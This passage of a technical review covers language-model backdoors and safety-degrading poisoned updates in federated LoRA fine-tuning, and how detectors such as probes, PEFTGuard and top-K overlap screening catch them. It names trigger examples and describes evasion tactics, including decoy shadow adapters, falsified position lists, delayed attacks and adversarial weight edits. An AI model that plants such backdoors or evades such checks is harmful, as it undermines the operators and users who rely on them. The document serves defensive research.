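|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 11.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 51.2 | 10.9 | 0.40 |

Fifty backdoored examples, or 5% of the data, more than triple the concentration. Ten examples raise it only slightly, and a defender could easily mistake the increase for ordinary variation.

Harmless repeated examples can produce the same concentration as malicious ones. If 50 harmless recipes end with "Enjoy your meal!" and otherwise fit the same assumptions, the concentration is again 0.40. If the ordinary examples already share a strong pattern, a backdoor may not be the largest direction. The hypothesis is even weaker for safety-degrading updates, because a client that trains on varied, detailed answers to harmful questions doesn't repeat a single trigger and response.

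The algebra shows that repetition can concentrate an update, but not that malicious updates are more concentrated than honest ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured higher concentration in their backdoored adapters than in their clean ones, which is consistent with the narrow-channel explanation but doesn't rule out other differences between the two sets. They also cite *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) for the claim that simple trigger-to-response mappings dominate a backdoored update. But Luong and Chen studied clean LoRA updates to a base model that already contained the backdoor.

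### Does low rank make attacks harder?

A low-rank update might be easy to inspect partly because it has little capacity to encode an attack. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA is more resistant than full fine-tuning to backdoors but less resistant to untargeted poisoning.

The theory uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly two examples change a model's parameters. In full fine-tuning, one layer's direct contribution to this kernel depends on the inner product of the two inputs, xᵀx′. In LoRA it depends on xᵀAᵀAx′, where AᵀA is the same matrix that compresses the gradient. Under the usual initialisation, r of the eigenvalues of AᵀA are about 1/3 and the rest are zero. LoRA therefore starts out responding to only r directions of the layer's input, and less strongly than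 full fine-tuning does.

Liang and colleagues prove that two measures of the complexity of training are never higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. The theorems assume an infinitely wide network whose kernel stays constant during training, and a matrix A whose initial entries have a small enough variance. The basic version also assumes that only one layer differs between the two methods, but an extension covers all linear layers.

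Liang and colleagues connect the theorems to actual attacks with an informal argument, which is plausible but which the theorems don't establish. Someone planting a backdoor wants the triggered examples to push the model in a direction unrelated to the one the clean examples push it in, so that it can learn both. They argue that a simpler training process leaves less room for such a direction. Someone flipping labels wants the bad examples to interfere with the clean ones as much as possible, and by the same argument, having less room makes interference more likely.

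The main experiments used BERT-large, an older language model, on six two-way classification tasks, with a LoRA rank of 8 and five repeats of each run. When labels were flipped at random, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning. The gap was small for film reviews and larger for two tasks with question data, and it grew with the share of flipped labels. In the backdoor tests, which added a trigger to some examples and changed their labels to match, LoRA did up to 30% better on triggered test inputs, although the methods were about equal on one task. Raising the rank made LoRA more robust to label flipping but less robust to backdoors, as the theory predicted. Contrary to the theory, the initial variance of A had little effect on robustness to label flipping. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because the real weights change during training.

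The advantage against backdoors was much smaller in a generative model, Llama 3.2 3B, which was fine-tuned on instructions. Of these, 2% were poisoned so that a trigger would make the model answer requests it should refuse.

| Backdoor method | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90.9% | 84.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| VPI | 86.9% | 84.8% |

All six percentages are consistent with a test set of 99 requests, which would make the differences six, four and two requests. LoRA's low rank didn't prevent these attacks. The experiments measured only whether the attacks worked, so they provide no direct evidence about whether a defender could recognise them from the parameters. An attack that is hard to learn with a low-rank update could still be hard to detect once learnt.

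### Strength and persistence

Luong and Chen argue that when LoRA training on clean data fails to remove a backdoor from a poisoned base model, as it often does, the main problems are the update's strength and alignment. Strength is measured by the update's largest singular value, and alignment means which directions it strengthens. The more common explanation is that a low-rank update can't express enough.

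They analyse a linear classifier with inputs of length 1. In this report's notation, where ΔW already includes the scaling constant, the clean update overrides the backdoor if:

σ₁(ΔW) > [ρ_bd/(ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × σ₁(W)

ρ_bd measures how strongly the poisoned weights favour the attacker's answer on a triggered input. ρ_cl measures how strongly the update favours the correct answer on the clean input, and ρ_tr limits how much the trigger can change the update's effect. The denominator must be positive. If ρ_bd is 0.3, ρ_cl is 0.5 and ρ_tr is 0.2, the update's largest singular value must exceed that of the original weights. Luong and Chen's assumption makes ρ_bd only a minimum, but the result requires it to be the backdoor's actual strength, since a stronger backdoor would be harder to override.

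In BERT and RoBERTa, they found that the largest singular values of LoRA updates were far below those of the original weights in every layer they plotted. They also tested whether the backdoors survived clean training. The results below are for a rare-word trigger and show the share of triggered inputs that still produced the attacker's answer afterwards. RoRA, their modified version of LoRA, slightly weakens the base weights during training, discourages the update from overlapping with the main directions of those weights, and afterwards scales the update up to match the weights' strength.

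| Model | Task | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Film reviews | 99.7% | 77.6% | 7.5% |
| RoBERTa | Film reviews | 99.7% | 13.8% | 6.5% |
| LLaMA | Film reviews | 100% | 33.7% | 2.3% |
| BERT | Grammar | 100% | 99.6% | 4.9% |
| RoBERTa | Grammar | 100% | 99.9% | 5.7% |
| LLaMA | Grammar | 100% | 100% | 30.2% |

RoRA has the same limit on rank as LoRA, so low rank can't be the whole explanation for LoRA's failure. Full fine-tuning has no such limit and still failed on the grammar task. Stronger updates aren't enough by themselves either. When Luong and Chen scaled up ordinary LoRA updates after training, the backdoor weakened sharply only at large scales, and very large scales also damaged accuracy on clean inputs. RoRA was less reliable against whole-sentence triggers, which still worked 60% of the time in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa on the grammar task.

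A similar argument applies to a malicious update that has to override the base model's refusals. In a linear classifier with inputs of length 1, an update can change the gap between two answers' scores by at most √2 × σ₁, where σ₁ is the update's largest singular value. If the model prefers refusing by 10 points, the attacker needs a σ₁ of more than about 7.1. An honest client needs an equally large σ₁ to overturn an equally strong preference. A language model has many layers, so an attacker may be able to spread the change across them and keep the singular values of each layer's update small.

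## Can a server recognise malicious clients from their updates?

Tao and colleagues trained a small linear classifier to detect malicious uploads. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B with three attackers among ten clients, it flagged every malicious upload and at most 7.5% of the honest ones. It doesn't require access to the clients' data or an honest majority of clients. But the malicious clients trained on different datasets from the honest ones, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the datasets rather than harmful training.

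### From an upload to a suspicion score

The server trains the classifier, or probe, before the federation starts. It simulates ten rounds of training in which half the clients use unsafe answers, and it records how each simulated client's B matrices change. Once the real training begins, the probe scores a client like this:

1. Take the adapters in the model's first layer only. Subtract the B matrices that the client started the round with from the ones it has after t training steps: ΔB = B_t − B_0.
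2. Write all the entries of these differences as one long list, x.
3. Scale the list to length 1: x̃ = x/‖x‖.
4. Compute the suspicion score s = σ(v·x̃ + c), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The last step is logistic regression. The list v holds one learned weight for each entry of x̃, c is a learned constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. For example, if x were (3, 4), x̃ would be (0.6, 0.8). With v = (−2, 5) and c = −1, the sum is 1.8 and the score is 0.86. Tao and colleagues count a score of 0.8 or more as malicious, so they would flag this update.

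Because of the scaling in step 3, the probe uses only the direction of the change. An attacker can't lower the score by shrinking the whole update, and an honest client doesn't look suspicious just because its update is large. The entries of B are comparable between clients only if the clients share the same A, as they normally do within a federated round.

The paper doesn't specify which matrices carry adapters, but its total of 3.41 million trained parameters matches rank-8 adapters on the query and value projections, two of the weight matrices in each attention layer. In Llama 3.1 8B these have 4096 and 1024 outputs, so the two first-layer B matrices would hold 8 × (4096 + 1024) = 40,960 numbers. This figure and the next are calculated rather than taken from the paper. If the simulation also used three clients per round and ten steps per client, it produced 300 updates for the probe to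 learn from. With so many more inputs than updates, only the probe's results on new updates are informative.

### From scores to weights

When a client scores above 0.8, Tao and colleagues reduce its weight, w, in the average rather than rejecting the client. They propose three ways of setting w.

The client-level version uses the score after the client's last training step. It turns the score into a penalty g, then averages 1 − g over all the rounds in which the client has taken part:

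g(s) = ½ σ(10(s − 0.4)) if s ≤ 0.8

g(s) = ½ [1 + σ(10(s − 0.9))] if s > 0.8

A score of 0 gives a weight of 0.99, a score of 0.8 gives 0.51, and a score just above 0.8 gives 0.37. Even a client that scores 1 every time keeps a weight of 0.13.

The step-level version scores the client after each of its ten training steps. If h steps look honest and m look malicious, the server updates two running totals and takes the honest share:

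H ← 0.95H + h

M ← 0.95M + m

w = H/(H + M)

The factor 0.95 makes old evidence count for less. Suppose both totals start at zero, all ten steps look honest in a client's first round, and five look honest and five malicious in its second. Then H is 14.5, M is 5 and the weight is 0.74.

In the shadow-level version, each client also trains a second adapter, which never becomes part of the global model and exists only for the probe to score. If a fraction ρ of its steps look malicious, the weight is:

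w = (1 − ρ)⁷

One suspicious step in ten roughly halves the weight, to 0.48. Five in ten reduce it to 0.008.

Whichever version it uses, the server then computes a weighted average, where n_k is the number of examples client k trained on:

new adapter = old adapter + Σ_k [n_k w_k / Σ_j n_j w_j] × update_k

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary FedAvg. Because of the division, if the server happens to pick three malicious clients and gives each a weight of 0.01, their relative weights are the same as if they were all trusted. The server therefore skips any round whose average weight is below 0.2.

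Under the client-level version, one attacker that scores 1 has about 6% of the influence on the average when the other two clients are honest and score 0, compared with 33% under FedAvg. With two such attackers and one honest client, the attackers together have 21% of the influence, and the server doesn't skip the round, because the average weight is 0.42. The shadow-level version can reduce an attacker's weight to zero.

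### Did the global model stay safe?

In the main experiments, three of the ten clients were malicious. Tao and colleagues tested the final models on AdvBench with a phrase-matching rule, similar to Ye and colleagues' refusal count, and with the MD-Judge safety classifier. They measured helpfulness by having GPT-5-mini score the answers to the first question in each MT-Bench conversation out of ten. The table shows the results when the honest clients trained on LMSYS-Chat and the malicious ones on BeaverTails. LASA filters updates layer by layer according to their size and direction.

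| Server's method | Llama: rule-based safety | Llama: helpfulness | Qwen: rule-based safety | Qwen: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attackers | 90.77% | 2.72 | 97.69% | 5.14 |
| Plain average | 51.73% | 3.18 | 60.77% | 5.15 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.19% | 2.96 | 72.88% | 5.16 |
| DnC | 60.00% | 2.95 | 80.58% | 4.58 |
| FLAME | 52.50% | 3.03 | 77.88% | 4.45 |
| LASA | 61.73% | 3.01 | 67.50% | 4.47 |
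| Client-level probe | 84.42% | 3.05 | 69.04% | 5.14 |
| Step-level probe | 88.85% | 3.07 | 70.38% | 5.04 |
| Shadow-level probe | 91.92% | 3.20 | 97.88% | 5.17 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, all three versions of the probe restored most of the lost safety. On MD-Judge's stricter measure, the attack cut the score from 76% to 15%, and the probes brought it back to 66–77%. None of the older rules raised the rule-based score by more than ten points in any of the four dataset combinations. Those rules had only three uploads per round to compare, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments, which is too few for some of them to work as designed.

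The client-level and step-level probes did less well on Qwen2.5 7B. On this pair of datasets, they did worse than Multi-Krum, DnC and FLAME, though they beat all the older rules on the other three pairs. The shadow-level probe kept the score above 97% on all four pairs. The preprint by Tao and colleagues includes DnC and FLAME in the Qwen comparison, but the conference version omits them.

Tao and colleagues don't explain the weak Qwen results, and they give detection rates only for Llama. Drift seems a likely cause, because the probe learns from early updates, and later updates look less like them as the global model changes. The version that worked used the shadow adapter, which avoids this problem.

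Small differences between methods in helpfulness or safety could easily be chance, unlike a rise from 52% to 92%. The results list a federation without attackers twice for each honest dataset, once beside each malicious dataset, although no client used the malicious data. The two helpfulness scores for LMSYS-Chat on Llama are 2.72 and 2.90, and the two safety scores for WildChat are 84.81% and 82.31%. A larger gap in helpfulness with WildChat and BeaverTails may deserve attention, since the step-level probe left Llama at 3.02, compared with 3.95 for both plain averaging and the client-level probe.

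A probe has a big advantage over outlier-detection rules when many clients are malicious. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails on Llama, the shadow-level probe kept the rule-based safety score at 92–94% as the share of malicious clients rose from 20% to 50%. But when half the clients were malicious and the honest ones used WildChat, MD-Judge rated only 37–42% of answers safe, compared with about 53% without attackers, even though the probe made almost no mistakes. A likely reason is that the Llama base model learns refusals from the honest clients, and only five of them were left.

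### How often was the probe right?

The paper's appendix gives detection rates for Llama. The first number in each cell of the table is the share of malicious updates the probe caught, and the second is the share of honest updates it flagged by mistake. Three of the ten clients were malicious.

| Malicious data / honest data | Client-level | Step-level | Shadow-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails / LMSYS-Chat | 100%, 7.5% | 98%, 4.75% | 100%, 0% |
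| BeaverTails / WildChat | 100%, 2.5% | 100%, 11.75% | 100%, 0% |
| Machine-written / LMSYS-Chat | 100%, 7.5% | 99%, 7.75% | 100%, 0% |
| Machine-written / WildChat | 100%, 5% | 100%, 9.75% | 100%, 0% |

These rates are excellent, but they come from only ten clients. The client-level percentages are consistent with 60 uploads per setting, from three clients in each of the first 20 rounds. If so, 7.5% means three mistakes among 40 honest uploads. Each client had a fixed set of 500 examples, so the probe was tested repeatedly on the same three attackers and seven honest clients. The results provide much less evidence about how well it would recognise other clients.

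The client-level probe made more mistakes in some other settings. With two attackers among ten clients and LMSYS-Chat as the honest data, it flagged 13% of honest uploads, and six of the 20 uploads it flagged were honest. Tao and colleagues report rates only at the 0.8 threshold and give no AUROC, so it's unclear whether a different threshold would have avoided these mistakes.

### What the server has to take on trust

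The client-level version needs only the matrices that clients upload anyway. The other two require evidence that only the client can produce.

The step-level version requires someone to score the B matrices after each of the ten steps. Sending them to the server would add little to the upload, because the probe reads only the first layer. If the probe has 40,960 inputs, the nine extra sets of matrices would add about 11%. But the server can't tell whether the intermediate matrices came from the same training run as the final ones.

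The shadow adapter is a bigger problem because the client has to train it, as the server doesn't have the client's data. Tao and colleagues report that training it doubles the trained parameters and the GPU memory, from 20.62 to 41.24 gigabytes, but adds only five minutes to a run of over two and a half hours. They don't say how a server would check that the client trained the shadow adapter on the same examples as the real one. A malicious client could train the shadow on 500 ordinary public conversations and the real adapter on unsafe answers. If the probe then classified every shadow step as honest, the client would get a weight of 1.

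The near-perfect shadow results are therefore good evidence that updates from these datasets differ when everyone starts from the same point, but only weak evidence that the server would catch an attacker who knows about the defence.

The client-level and step-level versions have a different weakness, because they assume that clients don't change after round 20. Their precision falls as training goes on, so the server stops updating the clients' weights at that point and uses the same ones for the remaining 80 rounds. An attacker who trains honestly until round 20 can then switch to training on unsafe answers and keep almost full weight. In *PEFT-as-an-Attack*, which used heavier local training, about five rounds of attack were enough to do lasting damage. An honest client that the probe misjudged early on would also keep its low weight for the rest of training.

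Freezing the weights also assumes that the server has drawn every client at least once by round 20. With ten clients and three drawn per round, the chance of missing a particular client is 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%. With 100 clients and still three drawn per round, it would be 54%, and the server would need another rule for clients first drawn after round 20.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge three limits: clients must start from the same random matrices as the simulation used to train the probe, the probe may work poorly on another base model, and updates drift over many rounds. The first limit seems manageable in a standard federation, because the server broadcasts the starting matrices and can reuse the ones from its simulation, but it would be an obstacle if clients chose their own. Because of the second, the server may need a new set of labelled malicious updates for every base model. Drift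 is partly the same problem as mismatched starting matrices, because once A has moved away from its starting values, the entries of B no longer mean quite what they did when the probe was trained.

### Malice or dataset?

Tao and colleagues conclude that benign and malicious updates have separable patterns. Their first piece of evidence is a set of plots, made with principal component analysis and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), in which the two kinds of update form separate groups. LDA uses the labels to find the direction in which the groups differ most, so with enough dimensions it would separate even randomly labelled updates. How much the plots prove depends on how many dimensions the principal component analysis kept, which the paper doesn't report. The detection rates on new updates are much better evidence.

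Even those rates can't show that the probe detects harm, because the honest and malicious datasets probably differ in other ways. The server trained its probe on other examples from the same datasets, so a probe that had only learned to recognise BeaverTails would score just as well.

The choice of the first layer makes this a serious worry. After one step of plain gradient descent, the change in B is proportional to −Σ δₜ(Axₜ)ᵀ, where xₜ is the layer's input at token t and δₜ is the gradient at its output. In Llama's first layer, the query and value matrices receive an xₜ that depends only on the token itself, because attention has not yet mixed in information from the surrounding text, as it has in deeper layers. The words in the training data therefore enter the update directly. But the gradients δₜ depend on context and on the target answers, so information about harm can reach the first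 layer too. We can't tell from the detection rates which of the two the probe relies on.

Suppose honest clients train a film assistant on long chats, and a malicious client trains it to answer short questions about endings. A probe could separate them perfectly by length. It would then flag an honest client that trains on short trivia questions and miss an attacker that reveals endings in long chats.

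A fair control would give two clients the same 500 questions, but one client's answers would decline to reveal the ending and the other's would reveal it. The answers should also match in length and style, since refusals tend to be short and similar. If the probe could still distinguish the clients, the questions couldn't be the reason. BeaverTails would be a convenient source because its answers to harmful questions are labelled safe or unsafe. Tao and colleagues report no control of this kind.

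The probe worked across four combinations of two honest and two malicious datasets, so its success doesn't depend on one unusual dataset. But each combination may have its own difference that gives the malicious data away. Training a probe on BeaverTails and testing it on the machine-written attacks would have been more informative.

A detector of public datasets may be enough for a server operator if real attackers use those datasets, but it could also flag the most useful honest clients. A hospital that contributes careful refusals to dangerous questions about drugs has data with the same topics and format as BeaverTails. If the probe relies on topic and format, it will reduce the hospital's weight, even though its data teaches the model to be safe.

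### Attackers with the same data as everyone else

Backdoor experiments come closer to a fair control, because attackers usually modify ordinary training data. In *INDEXGUARD*, Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026) divided one dataset among all clients. Each attacker added a trigger to 5% of its examples and changed their answers to match. The other 95% were the same kind of data as everyone else's, so a detector couldn't have recognised the attackers by where their data came from.

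Their method uses surprisingly little information. Each client works out how much every entry of its query and value adapters has changed, and reports only the positions of the K entries that changed most. It doesn't report the size or even the sign of the changes. The server compares two clients by the overlap of their lists:

overlap = (number of positions on both lists)/K

If K is 1,000 and two lists share 300 positions, the overlap is 0.3. The server groups clients with high overlap, then excludes any group whose members are unusually similar, unless it is the largest group. Attackers with the same trigger should change some of the same entries, while honest clients' changes should vary more. The method needs no labelled attacks. Because the server compares lists rather than the updates themselves, it can use secure aggregation to sum the approved clients' updates without seeing any individual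 update.

Dogani and colleagues tested 30 clients, six of them malicious. The triggers were rare words, an inserted sentence, an unusual sentence structure or a particular writing style. The AUROC ranged from 0.982 to 1.000 on news topics and film reviews, and was 1.000 on two instruction-following datasets.

The differences behind these scores are small. In one example with nine attackers, who used writing style as the trigger, the overlap was 0.28–0.41 between two attackers, 0.24–0.33 between two honest clients, and 0.20–0.29 between an attacker and an honest client. No single comparison would reliably identify an attacker. The server succeeds by combining many comparisons, which it can't do if there is only one attacker.

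The method also works best when the attackers all use the same trigger, which Dogani and colleagues argue is the more dangerous case. Three attackers sharing a trigger made the backdoor work almost 99% of the time by round nine, compared with an average of only 33% by round ten when they used different triggers. The main experiments ran for about 30 rounds, though, so a patient attacker could wait longer.

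Honest clients varied less in these tests than they might in practice. Dogani and colleagues gave clients different proportions of each label, and accuracy on the rare-word trigger fell only from 99.1% to 97.2% when the proportions were more uneven. But within each experiment, every client had the same task. In *PEFT-as-an-Attack*, outlier rules stopped working as a detection method when the honest clients had two different tasks. With two tasks, the server might find two groups of honest clients and exclude the smaller one for being too cohesive.

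Harmless repetition could also look like an attack. If a few honest clients come from one company whose documents all end with the same legal notice, their updates might overlap in much the same way as those of attackers who share a trigger.

Since clients write their own lists, an attacker can lie. Dogani and colleagues tested attackers who mixed harmless-looking positions into their lists. When only 10% of the positions that could give the attacker away remained, the AUROC fell to 0.55 and the accuracy to 71%. If six of the 30 clients were malicious, as in the main tests, flagging nobody would have had an accuracy of 80%. The paper describes a trade-off in which attackers who are harder to detect have weaker backdoors. Without any defence, the success rate was 55% at this level of disguise and 82% when half of these positions remained. It's hard to see why this trade-off should exist, because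 lying about the list doesn't change the update. An attacker could presumably send a harmless list with its strongest backdoor. To prevent this, Dogani and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a client prove that its list matches its update without revealing the update.

### Is A or B the better signal?

Tao and colleagues inspect only the B matrix. In *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found B too unstable for detection and relied on the A matrix instead. The two groups studied different things, which may explain the apparent disagreement.

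| | Tao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clients' models | The same language model | Convolutional or recurrent image classifiers |
| Attack | Training on unsafe answers | Flipped labels or altered updates |
| Evidence | Direction of the change in B | Singular values of A |
| Decision | Probe trained on labelled updates | Distance from the round's average |
| Main result | Safety and detection rates | Accuracy on images |

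In the image experiments, ten clients used two quite different kinds of neural network. Their matrices have different shapes, so the server can't compare them entry by entry. It can compare singular values, because every A has eight of them at rank 8. The method, called Horus, summarises them with two features. R is the share of their total that belongs to the five largest, and E is their spectral entropy, which is higher when the values are more equal. The server then scores each client by how unusual these features are:

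score = λ|(1 − R) − mean of (1 − R)| + (1 − λ)|E − mean of E|/(standard deviation of E)

The means and the standard deviation come from the clients in the same round, and λ sets the balance between the features. An attack raises the score whether it concentrates A in a few directions or spreads it out.

Zhang and colleagues applied this score to matrix A, matrix B and both together. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, against an attack that alters updates directly. The final global accuracy was 48.37% with A, 37.60% with B and 39.77% with both. They explain that B changes a lot even in honest clients, so a server that relies on it excludes them by mistake.

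That explanation is plausible, but accuracy is an indirect measure of detection. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many attackers or honest clients the server excluded. They suggest, as an example, excluding clients that score above the round's 95th percentile. With ten clients, this would normally exclude exactly one, even if none were attackers. These experiments had two attackers, so if they used that threshold, the server could never have caught both in the same round.

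The singular values of A would probably have been useless to Tao and colleagues for recognising malicious clients. Their clients trained with AdamW for ten steps per round at a learning rate of 0.00005, so an entry of A could move by only about 0.0005 in a round. Its random starting value can be as large as 0.016 in a layer with 4096 inputs, so after one round A would still consist almost entirely of the random numbers that all the clients share. B starts at zero, so its values after the first round come entirely from training.

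Zhang and colleagues' clients trained for much longer, making ten passes through their own data before the federation started and then one pass in each of 200 rounds. In the plotted example, the five largest singular values of A make up more than 90% of the total. The share would be 62.5% if all eight were equal, as they roughly are in a wide random matrix. This suggests that training had changed A a great deal, so its singular values could carry information about the data.

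The papers differ in their features as well as their training. Singular values describe how an update is spread over its directions but not which directions those are, while Tao and colleagues' probe uses only direction. B could easily have an erratic spread and a recognisable direction. Neither paper tests the other's feature, so their results don't show that one matrix is better in general. B is the more sensible matrix to check for a short round of language-model training from a shared start.

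Some detectors use parts of the model other than the two LoRA matrices. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) screens clients by the changes in their normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing between other parts of the model. The server needs no labelled examples of attacks. It compares these changes with a record of earlier clients' changes and, if the clients fall into two groups, keeps the group that deviates less from that record. In a test with 200 clients, 40% of them training on corrupted text, the resulting models predicted text better than those from six other defences. But these clients trained entire models from scratch. Standard LoRA keeps the normalisation layers frozen, so clients that use it upload no such changes.

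## Can a finished adapter be recognised as backdoored from its weights?

Two detectors have separated backdoored adapters from clean ones almost perfectly using only their weights. One, PEFTGuard, feeds the whole update to a neural network, and the other reduces it to 20 numbers. Both were trained on labelled adapters that closely resembled the ones in their main tests. The results are therefore good evidence that weights can reveal backdoors like those in the training data, but weaker evidence that these detectors could screen uploads from strangers.

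Screening would be useful because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people are more willing to try an adapter than a whole model from an unknown publisher. A downloader has only the finished file, but they can train a classifier on adapters with known histories and apply it to the new one.

### A library of backdoors

Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a library of 13,300 adapters, to train and test PEFTGuard. The paper's list adds up to 5,900 clean adapters and 7,400 backdoored ones. They made each adapter by fine-tuning a model on a random sample from a dataset. For the backdoored adapters, they poisoned 5% of the examples.

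The adapters that classify film reviews or news stories have one of four triggers:

- a rare word such as "cf"
- a fixed sentence about watching a 3D film with friends
- a particular grammatical structure
- a biblical writing style

The trigger makes the adapter classify any review as "positive" or any news story as "World". In a question-answering dataset, the phrase "no cross, no crown" produces the answer "idiot". In two instruction-following datasets, the trigger produces toxic text.

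Someone using these adapters normally would be unlikely to notice a backdoor. The clean film-review adapters were 97% accurate and the backdoored ones 96–97%, while the triggers worked 94–100% of the time.

PADBench is less varied than its size suggests. About 8,300 of its adapters come from a single instruction dataset, toxic-backdoors-hard, whose trigger is a sentence containing the words "Manchester United". These adapters differ in base model, rank, LoRA variant and which matrices are trained, but the attack is always the same.

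### Reading a billion numbers

PEFTGuard classifies an adapter like this:

1. Multiply B and A to get the composed updates for the query and value matrices in every layer.
2. Stack these updates into one block of numbers (a tensor).
3. Shrink the block with a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across each matrix.
4. Pass the result through several fully connected layers, which output "clean" or "backdoored".

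Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so the block contains 64 matrices of 4096 × 4096 entries, or just over a billion numbers. At 32-bit precision it takes up about 4 gigabytes, compared with 17 megabytes for the rank-8 factors behind it. But the block has the same shape at any rank, and an attacker can't change it by scaling B up and A down. A base model with different dimensions still needs a new classifier.

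For each attack, Sun and colleagues used 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters and held out a fifth for testing. They trained the classifier three times and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy followed by AUROC for Llama 2 7B text-classification adapters.

| Trigger | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100%, 1.000 | 100%, 1.000 |
| Fixed sentence | 98.33%, 0.996 | 99.33%, 0.997 |
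| Grammatical structure | 99.33%, 0.998 | 99.00%, 0.984 |
| Biblical style | 100%, 1.000 | 99.67%, 1.000 |

PEFTGuard was also 100% accurate on the question-answering dataset and both instruction datasets. With a new classifier trained for each base model, its accuracy was 98–100% on seven language models. On one of the instruction datasets, 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy.

Four older detectors did much worse. On film-review adapters for RoBERTa, a smaller language model, their accuracy ranged from 50% to 88%. The best of them, MNTD, runs tuned inputs through the model and classifies its internal responses. On instruction-following adapters for Llama 2, MNTD's accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as guessing.

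PEFTGuard also recognised backdoors that hardly worked. Sun and colleagues made some adapters with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. The trigger worked only 11% of the time in these adapters, but a PEFTGuard classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters was still 100% accurate. Catching such adapters is useful because even an unreliable backdoor can cause harm. But the result suggests that the classifier recognises traces of the poisoned training data, whether or not the model has properly learnt the behaviour.

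### Unfamiliar attacks

Sun and colleagues also tested PEFTGuard on attacks missing from its training data. They trained a classifier on news adapters with one type of trigger and tested it on news adapters with another. Accuracy was below 60% in nine of the 12 combinations.

The AUROC was usually higher than the accuracy. For example, a classifier trained on biblical-style triggers had an accuracy of 50% on grammatical triggers but an AUROC of 0.849. It scored most backdoored adapters above most clean ones, but presumably put all adapters of both kinds on the same side of its threshold. A defender with some examples of the new attack could move the threshold, but the attack would then no longer be unfamiliar.

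Training on more attacks helped a lot. Sun and colleagues trained three classifiers on three types of trigger at once, using a method that encourages a network to form similar representations of adapters with the same label. They then averaged the classifiers' parameters and tested the averaged classifier on the fourth type.

| Unfamiliar trigger | Best classifier trained on one attack | Classifier trained on the other three |
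|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 56.67% | 90% |
| Fixed sentence | 61.33% | 93% |
| Grammatical structure | 54.33% | 91% |
| Biblical style | 95.33% | 95% |

These results are encouraging, although the unfamiliar adapters differed from the familiar ones only in their trigger. They had the same base model, news dataset and target answer.

In PEFTGuard, a classifier trained on rank-256 adapters was at least 96% accurate at ranks from 8 to 2048. Another, trained on ordinary LoRA adapters, was at least 99% accurate on three close variants of LoRA. On AdaLoRA, however, its accuracy was 50% and its AUROC was 0.000. An AUROC of zero means that the classifier separated the two groups perfectly but in the wrong direction, rating every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. So a backdoor can have a strong effect on the weights, but that effect can look different under different training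 methods.

### Altered adapters

An attacker could also try to change an adapter's weights after training so that PEFTGuard no longer recognises it. Sun and colleagues tried adding random noise, but this never worked, even with enough noise to damage the adapter. They then considered a stronger attacker who trains a copy of the detector on the same data and adjusts the adapter's weights to fool the copy.

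The strongest adjustments got up to 100% of the adapters past PEFTGuard, but the backdoors then worked less than half of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that an attacker must sacrifice a lot to evade the detector. Their more moderate adjustments seem to sacrifice less. Some of these got about 65% of the adapters past the detector and left accuracy on film reviews at 97%, while the backdoors still worked 79% of the time on average. However, the success rate varied greatly between adapters, and the averages don't show whether the backdoors still worked in the adapters that got past.

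### Removing the backdoor

A downloader who finds a backdoor can delete the adapter, but may want to repair it if it is useful. Sun and colleagues tried three repairs on a film-review adapter whose trigger was a fixed sentence, using 2,500 clean reviews of each kind.

| Method | Backdoor success | Accuracy on clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 100% | 96.88% |
| Fine-tuning on clean reviews | 9.80% | 93.92% |
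| Preference training (DPO) | 0% | 64.56% |
| Fine-mixing | 7.20% | 96.12% |

Preference training teaches the model to prefer the correct answer on inputs that contain the trigger, so the defender must already know the trigger. This training also ruined the adapter. Fine-mixing combines the backdoored weights with the base model's original ones, which removes part of the update, and then fine-tunes the mixture on clean data. This method worked best. Even without an attack, 4.6% of the triggered reviews produced the attacker's answer, so 7.2% is close to the lowest rate achievable. However, fine-mixing requires the defender to know the adapter's task and have clean data for it, and the test covered only one kind of backdoor.

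### Twenty numbers instead of a billion

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues showed that a detector may not need the whole update. Theirs uses only the query, key, value and output attention matrices in layer 21. For each matrix's composed update, it computes the largest singular value, Frobenius norm, concentration, spectral entropy and kurtosis. It then standardises the resulting 20 values and passes them to a logistic regression.

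Kurtosis is high when a few extreme values dominate a distribution. It is 1 for a list in which half the values are 1 and half are −1, and about 98 for a list in which one value in a hundred is 1 and the rest are 0. It might reveal a backdoor if the backdoor produces a few unusually large values and ordinary training changes the weights more evenly.

To save computation, the detector takes the singular values from an r × r matrix instead of the full update. It builds this matrix with QR decomposition, which splits a tall matrix into a matrix Q, whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and a small square matrix R. Applying it to B and to the transpose of A gives:

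B = Q_B R_B

Aᵀ = Q_A R_A

BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

Multiplying by Q_B or Q_Aᵀ only changes the coordinates in which the update is written, so it doesn't affect the non-zero singular values. The detector can therefore compute them from R_B R_Aᵀ.

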